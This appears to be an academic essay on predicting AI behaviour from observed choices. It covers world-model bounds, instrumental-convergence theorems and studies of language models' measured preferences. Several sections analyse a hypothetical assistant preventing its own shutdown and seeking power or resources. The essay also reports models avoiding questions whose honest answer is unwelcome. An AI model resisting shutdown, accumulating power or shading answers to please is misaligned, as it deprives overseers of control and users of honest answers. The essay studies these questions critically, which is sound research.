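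Some information about the new setting makes the system more predictable. Theorem 4 assumes that the observer and the system both know how common each context will be in the new setting. In one version of the medical example, the AI moves to a group of older patients, 90% of whom have a blood pressure of 1. Bellot and colleagues calculate that for those patients, the gap in favour of treatment 1 is at least −0.55 and the gap in favour of treatment 0 at least −1. These figures again rule out neither treatment. But Theorem 4 gives only a sufficient condition, so a system that doesn't meet it may still be predictable.

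Watching the system in more than one training setting can help a lot. Each setting gives lower and upper limits on what the system could expect from a decision, and by Theorem 2 the evaluator can use the tightest of them. Suppose the new setting will fix every patient's blood pressure at 1 and put everyone on a low-salt diet. If only 30 of every 100 patients in ordinary training have both, the evaluator can't rule out either treatment as the AI's choice. But suppose the AI has also worked in a trial where everyone ate a low-salt diet and 70 of every 100 patients had a blood pressure of 1. If treatment 1 worked for 65 of those 70 and treatment 0 for 10, then in the new setting treatment 1 will work for at least 65 of every 100 patients. Treatment 0 will work for at most 40, which are those 10 plus the 30 whose blood pressure was not 1 in the trial. The evaluator can now rule out treatment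 0, provided that the AI's world model matches both the trial and ordinary training.

Knowing something about causes can also help the evaluator predict the AI's choice. If no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and the result of treatment, the success rates among patients whose blood pressure is already 1 apply to everyone. Treatment 1 works for all of those patients, so the evaluator could predict that the AI will choose it. Bellot and colleagues show that the bounds also narrow under the weaker assumption that some measured variable accounts for any such common causes. In either case, the AI has to believe the assumption too.

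### When the assumptions are only roughly true

Real systems won't meet the three assumptions exactly. If the AI's probabilities are slightly wrong even in training, by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of the distance between two distributions, Bellot and colleagues estimate that the bounds in the medical example would loosen from −0.4 and −0.8 to about −0.55 and −0.88. If the AI doesn't always choose the better of two close options, the evaluator can rule out a decision only when another beats it by some margin λ. Prediction is harder in both cases but still possible.

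The assumption about utility is more delicate. Training may have left the AI with a goal that only resembles the one the evaluator can measure. Say that it cares about its own idea of recovery, *Y**, and not about the recorded result, *Y*. If *Y** could be anything, she can't predict anything. Bellot and colleagues suppose instead that when a patient gets better on the record, the AI also counts this as a recovery with a probability of at least α. The gap in favour of treatment 1 is then at least

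α × P₁(*Z* = 1, *Y* = 1) − 1,

where *Z* is blood pressure and P₁ is the probability when the AI gives treatment 1. With α at 0.9, this is 0.9 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.64. The corresponding figure for treatment 0 is 0.9 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.82.

The formula can never give a result above zero, because α and the probability are both at most 1. So this assumption alone never lets the evaluator rule out a treatment, however much data she has, even though these numbers look only a little worse than −0.4 and −0.8. The assumption limits only how often the AI regards a recorded success as a failure, so the AI might still regard every recorded failure as a success and count every patient on treatment 0 as cured.

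To make predictions, she would need to limit both kinds of disagreement. Suppose, as before, that 90 of every 100 patients already have a blood pressure of 1, and that the AI also counts at most 10% of recorded failures as recoveries. By its own standard, treatment 1 then works for at least 0.9 × 80 = 72 patients. Treatment 0 works for at most 37: the 20 recorded successes, 7 of the 70 recorded failures, and the 10 patients nobody has seen with that blood pressure. She could again rule out treatment 0, but she would have to get the limits on disagreement from somewhere other than the recorded results.

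Bellot and colleagues also ask what an observer can learn about a system's other beliefs, such as whether it thinks its decisions are harmful or unfair. On one common definition, treatment 1 harms a patient if he would have done better on treatment 0. In the original example, treatment 0 works for 40% of patients and treatment 1 fails for 40%, so the AI could believe that treatment 1 harms anywhere between 0% and 40% of patients. An observer can learn even less about whether the AI thinks its decisions are fair. On the definition they use, a decision is fair to a patient if it would have turned out equally well had he belonged to a different group. No behaviour in training can show that the AI believes its decisions are unfair by this standard, or close to fair.

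### Choosing the system's goals

All of this assumes that the system behaves as though it has a world model. Bellot and colleagues list conditions under which we can expect one, such as being able to adapt to a wide enough range of changes in the environment or being competent at a varied enough set of simple tasks. *General agents contain world models* (2025) shows that an observer can recover the world model of an agent with this competence from its behaviour, with limited error, even if the agent doesn't make the best possible choices given its beliefs.

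This suggests a way round the problem with the bet on rain. The evaluator could tell the assistant to win as many bets as it can, whatever the prizes are worth. If it adopted that goal and was still indifferent between betting on rain and betting on dry weather, she could conclude that it gives rain a probability of 1/2. She could learn more of its beliefs by setting it other goals, and use those beliefs to predict its choices in other settings. The method depends on the assistant adopting each goal she gives it. If it keeps valuing money more on wet days, she will again mistake a fact about its utilities for a fact about its beliefs.

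## Predictions meant to hold for most utility functions

The predictions so far have needed some information about the system's goal. Some writers on AI think the evaluator can make predictions without any. They argue that the travel assistant will probably do better at its goal, whatever that is, if it keeps running and has money to spend. The evaluator could then expect it to avoid being switched off and to look for money.

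The strongest reply to the triviality argument is that, although any behaviour fits some utility function, most utility functions favour certain kinds of behaviour. If that is right, an evaluator who is unsure which utility function a system has can still infer that some outputs are more likely than others.

### Survival and resources

Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar claim, now known as instrumental convergence. He listed survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Whether a system's only goal is to calculate digits of π or to make paperclips, it will produce more of them if it keeps running, and more still if it gets more computers.

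Bostrom claims that these things would help an agent reach a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, and that many intelligent agents will therefore probably pursue them. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, accepts that being a billionaire might be useful but does not plan to become one, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes the same point about robbing a bank. The money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

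A system may not pursue money even if money would be useful to it. Whether it does depends on the drawbacks, the risks and the alternatives, and what counts as a drawback depends on the system's goals. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument also needs an account of what it is to promote a goal. For an expected-utility maximiser, we can say that an act promotes the system's goals to the extent that it raises expected utility. We can then ask which acts have the highest expected utility for most utility functions.

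### Turner's theorem

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, made this question precise. They start with an environment with a finite number of states and a rule for how each action leads from one state to the next. Each state has a reward, and the system follows an optimal policy. They keep the environment fixed, vary the reward function, and ask which actions tend to be optimal.

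Suppose the company is about to switch off the travel assistant, which can allow the shutdown or prevent it. If it allows the shutdown, it stays off permanently. If it prevents the shutdown, it chooses one job to do permanently: booking flights, hotels or trains. We assume that its reward depends only on which of these four permanent states it ends up in, and we draw each state's reward independently from the same distribution. Each state is then equally likely to have the highest reward. The assistant stays on in three of the four, so preventing the shutdown is the better choice with probability 3/4.

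Turner and colleagues argue from permutations, so they don't need the rewards to be independent. Their argument works for any four different rewards, such as 9 for being off, 5 for flights, 2 for hotels and 1 for trains. An assistant with these rewards lets the company switch it off. If we swap the 9 with any of the other three numbers, the assistant stays on. Of the 24 ways to assign the four numbers to the four states, six give the 9 to being off and the other 18 favour staying on.

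The set of all such rearrangements is called an orbit. In the paper's sense, "most" reward functions favour one action over another if, in every orbit, at least as many members favour the first action as favour the second. The general theorem applies when the set of possible futures that one action opens up contains a copy of the set that another opens up, after some states are relabelled. The two sets must also meet conditions on how they connect to the rest of the environment. Swapping the relabelled states turns each reward function that favours the smaller set into a different one that favours the larger, so at least as many members of each orbit favour the larger set as favour the smaller.

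The best choice for a system that maximises its long-run average reward depends on where it can settle. A system can't leave the off state, so being off counts as only one place to settle, and most reward functions favour avoiding it if there are others. Turner and colleagues use the example of Pac-Man with a ghost close by on the left. Going left ends the game, while the other directions leave thousands of ways to carry on. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, although most of them are unrelated to the game's usual score.

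### Power

The paper's title refers to power, which it defines as the ability to achieve a range of goals. The power of a state *s* is

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)],

where V* is the most discounted reward that the system could collect starting from *s*, R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* already, and the average is over reward functions. If every reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, being off has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. The state in which the assistant chooses its job has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

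A move that leads to more power can be less likely to be the best one. In another small environment, one move leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and the other to a state with a power of 2/3, but the first move is best with a probability of only 1/3. That move gives access to one extra destination but is a detour on the way to any other. So an evaluator who could rank the assistant's options by power might still predict the wrong one.

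### Optimal for which options?

The theorem is about optimal policies, and Turner and colleagues say that learned policies are rarely optimal. They expect their main conclusions to carry over, but they don't claim to have proved that a superintelligent system would seek power.

One of the paper's own examples shows how imperfect knowledge can reverse the tendency. A system can go left, where it can reach two places, or right, where it can reach three. But two of the places on the right each require one exact action out of an enormous number of possible actions. A system that has explored for any realistic length of time won't have found either action, so in practice it can reach two places on the left and only one on the right.

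Our evaluator supposes that the assistant maximises expected utility, so she can assume that it chooses well given its beliefs. But then she has to count the options it believes it has. If it expects the company to switch it on again tomorrow and offer it the same three jobs, it doesn't expect to lose any of them by being switched off.

### Counting states

The 3/4 probability also depends on treating "off" as one state. Suppose the company replaces "off" with a sleep mode in which the assistant can settle into any of nine harmless dreams. There are then twelve permanent states, nine of them asleep. With rewards drawn as before, the probability that staying awake is best falls to 3/12, or 1/4.

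This is a small version of an objection by Thorstad, who imagines adding a network of states called Dreamland. Agents there count sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, Turner's theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If we believe this prediction, we have an easy way to make dangerous systems harmless. If we don't, presumably we expect a sophisticated system to treat all the dreams as much the same. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for that answer, but it means we can't predict what the system will do by counting states.

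I think whether nine dreams count as nine outcomes or one depends on what the system cares about, so the evaluator needs to know something about its goals before she can count the outcomes.

### From states to histories

Shah's construction assigned utility to histories, which include the system's own actions. If we define utility over histories, the tendency to survive can disappear.

Suppose a program plays a deterministic version of Pac-Man by pressing left or right ten times. Pressing left first kills Pac-Man, and the other nine presses then do nothing. If the program's utility depends only on the final screen, dying leaves one possible result and surviving leaves many. But if its utility depends on the whole history, including the presses, there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible histories, and 512 begin with the fatal press. Take any assignment of utilities to histories, and swap the utility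 of each history that begins with left with that of the history that begins with right and has the same nine presses afterwards. If dying was best before the swap, surviving is best after it, and vice versa. So exactly as many rearrangements of the utilities favour dying as favour surviving, and if we draw every history's utility in the same way, each first press is best with probability 1/2.

Moving from states to histories removes the tendency in Pac-Man because the program keeps pressing buttons after Pac-Man dies. An assistant that is off produces no outputs, so in the earlier example only one complete history begins with being switched off, and three begin with staying on. If we draw the utilities of those four histories from the same distribution, staying on is still best with probability 3/4. The tendency therefore disappears only when each first move leads to the same number of histories.

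The tendency also nearly disappears if the assistant cares much more about its first move than about what follows. Suppose we add a utility for preventing the shutdown and another for allowing it, and draw both from a range 100 times as wide as the range for the four permanent states. Staying on is then best only about 50.2% of the time.

AI Impacts gives a reason not to worry much about such utilities. Systems with anything like preferences probably start out caring about more ordinary things, such as money, points or clicks, and Grace expects them to resemble their earlier selves as they become more coherent. This claim about how AI systems develop is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the fact that a system maximises expected utility.

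### Rewards that nobody shuffled

Even if we agree on the states, the permutation argument gives equal weight to every rearrangement of the rewards, but training doesn't produce goals at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but suspect it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage bad kinds of power-seeking.

Thorstad has a good example of the problem. Faced with an old lady who wants to cross the street, Thorstad could help, rob, blackmail or murder her, and values these at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Of the 24 ways to rearrange the four numbers, 18 make some crime the best choice, just as 18 favoured staying on in our example. Adding more crimes to the list would raise the proportion, but it wouldn't make Thorstad any more likely to commit one. Thorstad's values came from upbringing and moral learning, not from assigning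 numbers to acts at random.

This objection undermines the figure of 3/4, but it doesn't show that learned systems will accept being switched off. Training can produce goals that nobody intended. In one experiment that Thorstad discusses, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it came to value collecting the keys as well. In settings with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. This goal wasn't a random draw, because keys had been useful in training. To judge whether the travel assistant will avoid being switched off, the evaluator would do better to ask whether training rewarded it for staying on. Depending on the answer, she could be more than 75% confident that it will avoid being switched off, or much less.

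Thorstad also objects that avoiding shutdown is much less than taking over. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. A system with the goal of saving whales would also seek power in their sense, since it would try to put itself in a good position to save them.

### Random desires

Gallow grants for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent's desires are random, and asks what we could then predict. These desires assign a number to each complete way the world might go, which can include the act the agent chooses. The numbers are independent and have the same average μ, and each is as likely to be a given amount above μ as below it.

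In any single choice between two acts, with no choices to follow, such an agent is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other. To see why, write *D*(*w*) for how much it desires world *w*, and P_A(*w*) and P_B(*w*) for the probability of *w* given each act. The difference in expected utility is

Σ (P_A(*w*) − P_B(*w*)) × (*D*(*w*) − μ).

Each term is distributed symmetrically about zero, and the terms are independent, so their sum is also symmetric about zero. So if the choice is between taking some money and leaving it, and no further choices follow, we should give each act a probability of 1/2.

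Random desires do favour some acts when there are more options or later choices. Gallow finds three such biases:

- Leaving less to chance. The expected utility of a gamble is an average over many worlds, so it is rarely extreme, and an act with a more certain result is more often the best of three or more. In one of Gallow's illustrations, the chances of choosing three acts are about 38%, 33% and 29%.
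- Keeping choices open. Suppose the agent can take today's prize and end the game, or wait and choose among later prizes. If there are three later prizes, waiting is best with probability 3/4, as in the shutdown example.
- Keeping one's desires. Suppose the agent will choose between two prizes tomorrow, but if it lets its desires change today, it will certainly take prize *a*. With its present desires it gets the better of two results, and otherwise it gets only one. If we draw the values of all three results alike, keeping its desires is best with probability 2/3, even though it may care about the change itself.

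*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues against the third bias, on the grounds that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals. This objection matters less for a maximiser of the kind the evaluator has in mind if its present utilities cover what happens after its goals change, because it will then judge the change by those utilities, as it would any other act.

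None of the three biases is a bias towards survival. Gallow imagines an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, and that faces the same choice again each time it survives. An agent with random desires is more likely to play the first round than to take the safe option, because more choices may follow. The biases also don't allow the evaluator to rule anything out. Gallow proves that if the agent can care about the act itself, then in a single choice among *n* acts it chooses each with probability at least 1/2^(*n*−1), which is 25% for three acts.

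### When options can't be ranked

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) is more sympathetic to the idea that power is useful for most goals. Tarsney also draws utilities at random, but assumes less about how they are drawn. The method must treat all outcomes alike, rule out no range of utilities in advance, and give zero probability to an agent being indifferent between all outcomes. For Tarsney, an agent's power depends on the set of lotteries over outcomes that it can bring about.

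If one position offers every lottery that another does and some more, an agent with a random utility function is more likely to choose the first. If the first position extends the set of lotteries in every direction, so that the agent can always shift a little more probability towards whatever it prefers, the agent is practically certain to choose it and will even take a small risk to get it. With some idealisation, survival usually enlarges the set, because an agent that survives can do nothing and let events unfold as if it had died. Money, energy and computing power may enlarge the set in every direction.

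But most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will choose. For example, suppose there are four outcomes and the agent can choose either a veto or a boost. The veto lets it rule out one outcome and gives the other three equal chances. The boost gives one outcome of its choice a 1/2 chance and the others 1/6 each.

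| The agent's utilities | Expected utility of the veto | Expected utility of the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please chooses the veto, and one that is hard to please chooses the boost. We can pick the odd outcome in each row at random, so neither row favours any outcome in advance. An evaluator who treats all outcomes alike therefore can't predict the choice unless she knows how the utilities are distributed.

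Tarsney thinks the prediction that an agent will seek power is stronger when the agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. Absolute power means the ability to bring about any outcome for certain, so no position has a higher expected utility, whatever the agent wants. The prediction is much weaker in a world with many powerful parties, where seeking power takes resources and is risky. Tarsney doesn't argue that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random.

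*The Veto Variable* (2026) instead derives the direction of the incentive from premises about persistence, without assigning probabilities to goals. But it grants Gallow that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction". An incentive of unknown size may be too weak to affect the choice. If the travel assistant slightly prefers to stay on but strongly prefers to follow instructions, it will let the company switch it off. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a related point about countries, which seek power but don't necessarily wipe out their competitors, since they may also care somewhat about people elsewhere.

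### Goals of broad scope

Bales thinks we could restore the premise of informativeness by limiting which utility functions a system may have. For example, we could require its goals to have broad scope, meaning that they concern much of the world over a long period.

Suppose one version of the travel assistant has a utility function that depends only on whether a single employee reaches tomorrow's meeting. Once it has booked a suitable flight, more money or time would hardly help. Another version's utility increases with the number of people who reach their meetings on time, anywhere, over the next hundred years. This version can almost always use more money, and if it were switched off tomorrow, it would lose nearly all the utility it could otherwise achieve. We could reasonably expect it to avoid being switched off if it could, unless it predicted that a better assistant would take over.

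This prediction is informative mainly because it assumes that the system's goals are broad. A system can satisfy all four axioms whether its goals are broad or narrow, so the evaluator would need other evidence that they are broad, perhaps from how similar systems have turned out. She would also need to know that no other goal, such as obeying the company, outweighs the broad one.

### The chess master

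Yudkowsky makes a separate point about prediction that doesn't depend on what most goals have in common. A novice watching a chess master play another novice can be confident that the master will win, but can't predict the master's next move. Someone who could always predict the master's moves could play just as well by making them.

To predict the result, the novice needs to know what the master is trying to do. If the master is trying to lose, perhaps to encourage a child, the master's skill makes a defeat more likely. The novice also needs to know how good the master is compared with the opponent, which chess ratings estimate from past results. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should average about 0.91 points a game, counting a draw as half a point.

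A chess player who maximises expected utility might want to win, to draw or to play a beautiful game. A weak player who wrongly believes that an early queen attack wins can maximise expected utility by playing one, even if the attack loses every time.

Even with both pieces of information, the novice can predict only the result, not the master's moves. Sometimes only one move avoids defeat, and the master will probably play it, but the novice has to find that move to predict it. Most positions allow several good moves, and knowing that the master will win doesn't help the novice predict which one the master will play.

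Similarly, an evaluator who is confident that the travel assistant will get the employee to his meeting still can't rule out that it will pay a stranger to give up a seat.

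## Whether the measured preferences of language models predict what they do

To predict the travel assistant's bookings, the evaluator needs to know which outcomes it prefers. If the assistant runs on a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to produce text, she can try to find out by describing two outcomes, asking which one it prefers, and repeating this for thousands of pairs. Several groups of researchers have done this with language models, and some have also checked whether a model's answers predict anything besides its answers to other such questions.

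### Fitting utilities to forced choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) compiled 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 language models two of these at a time, asked each model which it would prefer, and told it to reply with only "A" or "B". They asked about each pair several times, covering both orders, and calculated the share of answers favouring each outcome.

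They then fitted a Thurstonian model to these shares. It assumes that the utility of an outcome varies from one occasion to the next along a bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the language model picks *x* over *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ[(μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))],

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. Suppose the parrot has a mean of 1, a kayak has a mean of 0, and each has a variance of 0.5. The fraction is then 1, and Φ(1) is about 0.84, so the language model should pick the parrot 84% of the time. We can call the fitted means the model's elicited utilities.

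Answers need not fit such a formula. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, and the formula has only 1,000 adjustable numbers, two for each outcome. The researchers fixed the list of outcomes in advance, so they could not redescribe the outcomes later to make any behaviour count as maximising. If a language model had a firm but arbitrary preference within each pair, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle. In the largest models, fewer than 1% did. The fitted utilities also predicted the choices of larger models more accurately.

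Mazeika and colleagues then tested whether these utilities behave like those in expected utility theory. The fit estimates the distance between two outcomes based on how often the model's choice between them varies, but the same distances may not govern its choices between gambles. To test this, they added lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing, and fitted a utility to each lottery as if it were one more outcome. If $100 has a utility of 2 and nothing has a utility of 0, this lottery should have a utility of 1. The average gap between the fitted and expected utilities was smaller for more capable models, as measured by their scores on a broad exam-style benchmark.

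The error also shrank when the models had to supply the probabilities themselves. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was close to the average utility of particular Democratic candidates winning, weighted by their chances. This is substantial evidence that capable models answer such questions much as an expected-utility maximiser would.

The last test is the most relevant to the evaluator. Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which one painting a model would save from a fire at a particular museum. They compared each answer with the elicited utilities of all the possible answers. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. A random guess among the five options would do so 20% of the time.

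### Objections to the method

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that most studies of this kind collect stated preferences. For example, a model that says it would rather have a parrot than a kayak doesn't receive either. What people say they prefer differs systematically from what they choose when the choice has consequences, and the same may be true of models. The open questions raise the same worry, because naming a painting to save from an imaginary fire has no consequences either. Wang and colleagues also find many of the outcomes in *Utility Engineering* abstract or unrealistic.

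Pooling the two orders causes another problem for prediction. Suppose the travel assistant answers "A" to a certain pair whichever outcome comes first. The pooled answers then split evenly between the two outcomes, so the fit gives them equal utilities and predicts that each will be chosen half the time. The order of the options alone would have been enough to predict every answer.

A more basic objection, raised by Zhou and Ackerman (2026) in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, is that a model's ranking of outcomes does not establish that the preferred outcomes motivate it to do anything. Mazeika and colleagues, by contrast, take their results to suggest that larger models increasingly use their utilities to guide decisions. The utilities fitted to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, yet the same model may deny favouring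 any country when asked directly. An evaluator trying to predict how it would divide a real medical budget would have to guess which answer to rely on, if either.

### Why a one-token choice always fits

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show that part of the apparent evidence for utilities comes free with the way language models work. A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It then picks token *i* with probability

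P(*i*) = exp(*u*ᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*u*ⱼ/τ),

where *u*ᵢ is the token's logit and τ, the temperature, is a setting that controls how random the choice is.

This is the Boltzmann model of noisy choice again, with logits in place of expected utilities and 1/τ in place of β. Economists would call it a random-utility model, in which a chooser adds a random error to the utility of each option and takes the option with the highest total. Buchanan and Foster prove that, when the errors follow a certain standard distribution, this chooser picks each option with exactly the same probability as the language model does.

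The proof holds whatever the model has learned, so it applies equally to a network with random weights. If a researcher reports only that a model's choice between "A" and "B" fits a random-utility model, we therefore learn nothing about its preferences. This is a small-scale version of the argument that any behaviour maximises some utility function. Here the utilities belong to tokens in one prompt and may be quite different in the next, so we can learn about the model's preferences only from tests that compare several prompts.

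### Six tests on twelve models

Buchanan and Foster ran such tests with investment portfolios. In each prompt, they described two portfolios by expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk, and asked the model to choose one with a single token. They could read the logits directly for seven of the twelve models. For most of the other five, they estimated the probability of each choice from repeated answers.

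| Test | What a consistent chooser does | Scores of the twelve models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Answers with one of the labels on offer | 0.758 to 1 |
| Monotonicity | Favours a portfolio with a higher return and less risk | 1 for all |
| Continuity | Passes through indifference as a worse portfolio gradually becomes a better one | 1 for all |
| Transitivity | Doesn't go round in circles | 0.857 to 1 |
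| Reflexivity | Gives two identical portfolios equal chances | 0 to 0.836 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keeps the same odds between two portfolios when a clearly worse third one joins them | 0.122 to 0.920 |

The models were therefore consistent about risk and return but inconsistent about features of the menu that shouldn't matter. On the last test, a score of 0.5 means that adding the worse portfolio changed the odds between the other two by a factor of three, and a score of 0.122 means a factor of about 15. If the travel assistant behaved the same way, the evaluator couldn't safely use its choices between two flights to predict how often it would pick each when a slower, more expensive third flight was also listed.

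The models' bias towards a position in the list affected their choices only when the options were close in value, so the reflexivity score is less alarming than it looks. Buchanan and Foster showed the seven open models each pair in both orders and counted how often they picked the same position both times. This never happened when one portfolio was clearly better. It happened in 14% of pairs that traded return against risk, and in 42% of pairs that the researchers had designed to be equally good. To predict a choice between close options, the evaluator would need to know their order as well as their utilities.

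Leaving position aside, a simple formula described most of the open models' choices well. It gives a portfolio the value

*V* = μ − *b* × (σ² + μ²),

where μ is now the expected return, σ is the standard deviation, both in per cent, and *b* measures dislike of risk. All twelve models had a positive *b*, but the highest was nearly four times the lowest. Consider a safe portfolio with a return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and a risky one with a return of 12% and a standard deviation of 30%.

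| Model | *b* | Value of safe portfolio | Value of risky portfolio | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.003 | 4.6 | 8.9 | Risky |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.011 | 3.6 | 0.5 | Safe |

An evaluator who had measured *b* for each model could thus make different predictions for the two, but only if she kept the wording of the question fixed. When Buchanan and Foster presented the same portfolios in a compact list with less conversational text, Ministral's *b* fell from 0.011 to 0.004, which reverses the prediction in the table. For Llama 3.1 (8B), it fell from 0.009 to 0.0002, so the model's choices, which had seemed risk-averse, became almost risk-neutral. Gemma 4's *b* stayed between 0.004 and 0.005 in all three wordings they tried. Letting models reason before answering increased the effect of position in all four models that they tested this way.

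They also trained Llama 3.1 (8B) to have a particular attitude to risk, then measured that attitude on pairs of portfolios the model had not seen in training. The target for *b* was 0.0045, and they recovered 0.00456. The method can therefore detect a utility function that governs a model's choices, at least when the test has the same form as the training.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

Wang and colleagues tried to answer their own objection by giving the models' choices a consequence. Each of 20 models was given two tasks, named one on the first line of its reply, and then had to carry it out. Some tasks were questions, mostly from the website Quora. Others came from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work in 44 occupations. The researchers cut off replies to the GDPval tasks after 300 tokens to save money, but the models had no information about this limit when they chose.

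The models had strong preferences. In the experiment with questions, the gap between the most and least preferred types was usually over 600 points on a scale like that of chess ratings, so a model would choose the favourite about 97% of the time. Nearly all the models ranked explaining concepts high and recommending products or making ethical judgements low. They also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. This feature lowered a question's rating by 310 points, which reduced its chance of being chosen over an otherwise similar question from 50% to about 14%.

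In a third experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. They chose the shorter version more often when the work was tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. More capable models showed a larger difference.

In one study, what models wrote when left alone was a good guide to which questions they would choose to answer. Wang and colleagues first let models write about anything they liked. They then used a language model to compose questions that would call for similar writing, and added these to the list. For nearly every model, these became the most popular type of question, often by hundreds of points.

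An evaluator may also learn something about one model from others. Wang and colleagues compared models in pairs and found that the typical correlation between two models' rankings of question types was about 0.79. For professional work it was only 0.5 to 0.6, and a few pairs hardly agreed.

These experiments come closer to real behaviour than questions about parrots, because the choice determines what the model does next. But the travel assistant seldom chooses its task. An employee asks for a flight, and the evaluator wants to know how well the assistant will do this. Wang and colleagues suggest that models may put less effort into tasks they dislike, but they measured which tasks the models chose, not how well the models did them.

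### Working for a preferred outcome

Zhou and Ackerman tested directly whether elicited utilities affect the quality of a model's work. They began by repeating the method of *Utility Engineering* on seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. They used four groups of outcomes. Three involved saving various numbers of people from a given religion, people from a given country, or animals of a given species, and the fourth consisted of political policies. For each model and group, they held out 5% of the pairs of outcomes, fitted utilities to a sample of the rest, and predicted the model's answers to the held-out pairs.

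The predictions were right 94.4% of the time on average, and at least 88.9% of the time for every model and group. Some must have been easy, since a model will usually choose a thousand lives over one. But the policies don't involve such numbers, and predictions about them were still right 92.1% of the time on average.

Next, Zhou and Ackerman gave the models four kinds of writing to do: essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese into English. The prompt promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's text won a competition. The two versions of the prompt differed only in that outcome, which came from the top third of that model's own ranking in the first version and from the bottom third in the second. A model that cared about these outcomes and believed the promise would have more reason to write well in the first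 version.

Three other language models then compared the two texts without seeing what the sponsor had promised. They judged every pair in both orders, and the majority decided. There were 75 comparisons for each combination of model, task and group of outcomes, for a total of 8,400 pairs of texts.

To check that the judges could detect a difference in effort, Zhou and Ackerman ran three more comparisons with the same tasks. The win rate in the table is the share of comparisons, excluding ties, in which the first text beat the second.

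| First text | Second text | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written for a high-ranked outcome | Written for a low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Prompt urges the model to try hard | Same prompt without the urging | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| Prompt calls the model "world-class" | Prompt calls it "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Winning would fund something harmful | No outcome mentioned | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

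The preferred outcomes made no detectable difference. They did not reliably produce better work in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, whereas urging the model to try hard did in 25. That instruction also lengthened the reports on technical failures by about 66 words on average, compared with fewer than two for a preferred outcome.

Zhou and Ackerman ruled out several other explanations:

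- The outcomes might have been too similar in utility. But win rates didn't reliably rise with the size of the gap. The tenth of pairs with the largest gaps had the highest win rate, 57.3%, but there was no steady increase across the others.
- The models might already have been doing their best. But work for a preferred outcome was no better than the ordinary work that the instruction to try hard had easily beaten.
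- The models might have needed time to think about what was at stake. But letting them reason before writing their essays made no difference.

They tested programming as well as writing. Models solved 57.7% of a set of programming problems when a preferred outcome was at stake, 59.5% when a low-ranked one was, and 57.3% when nothing was.

### What the null result shows

The experiment is strong evidence against one prediction, that these models will do better work when a prompt promises something they ranked highly. The upper end of the interval is 53.6%, so any average effect on these four tasks is probably small. The judges could not separate the two texts in 4,535 of the 8,400 pairs, and counting each tie as half a win lowers the win rate from 51.2% to about 50.6%. But so many ties suggest that the judges might have missed slight improvements.

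It is less clear that the result counts against the models maximising expected utility, with the utilities that Zhou and Ackerman measured. A maximiser weighs an outcome's utility by how much its effort changes the chance of that outcome. Suppose a model assigns a 5% chance to the sponsor being real, and estimates that trying harder would raise its chance of winning by 20 percentage points. The average gap in utility between the two outcomes was 2.18 on the fitted scale, so the preferred outcome adds only 0.05 × 0.2 × 2.18, or about 0.02, to the value of trying harder. Even a slight preference for writing in its usual way could outweigh that. In the original forced choices, the model only had to name the outcome it preferred.

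The models wrote worse when winning would do harm, but this may not mean that they took the promise seriously. Zhou and Ackerman picked causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid helping. A model could have learned to respond badly to any prompt that mentions such a cause, whether or not it believes that anyone will fund it. Similarly, a model that has learned to follow instructions will try harder when the prompt tells it to, which needn't depend on how it ranks countries or policies.

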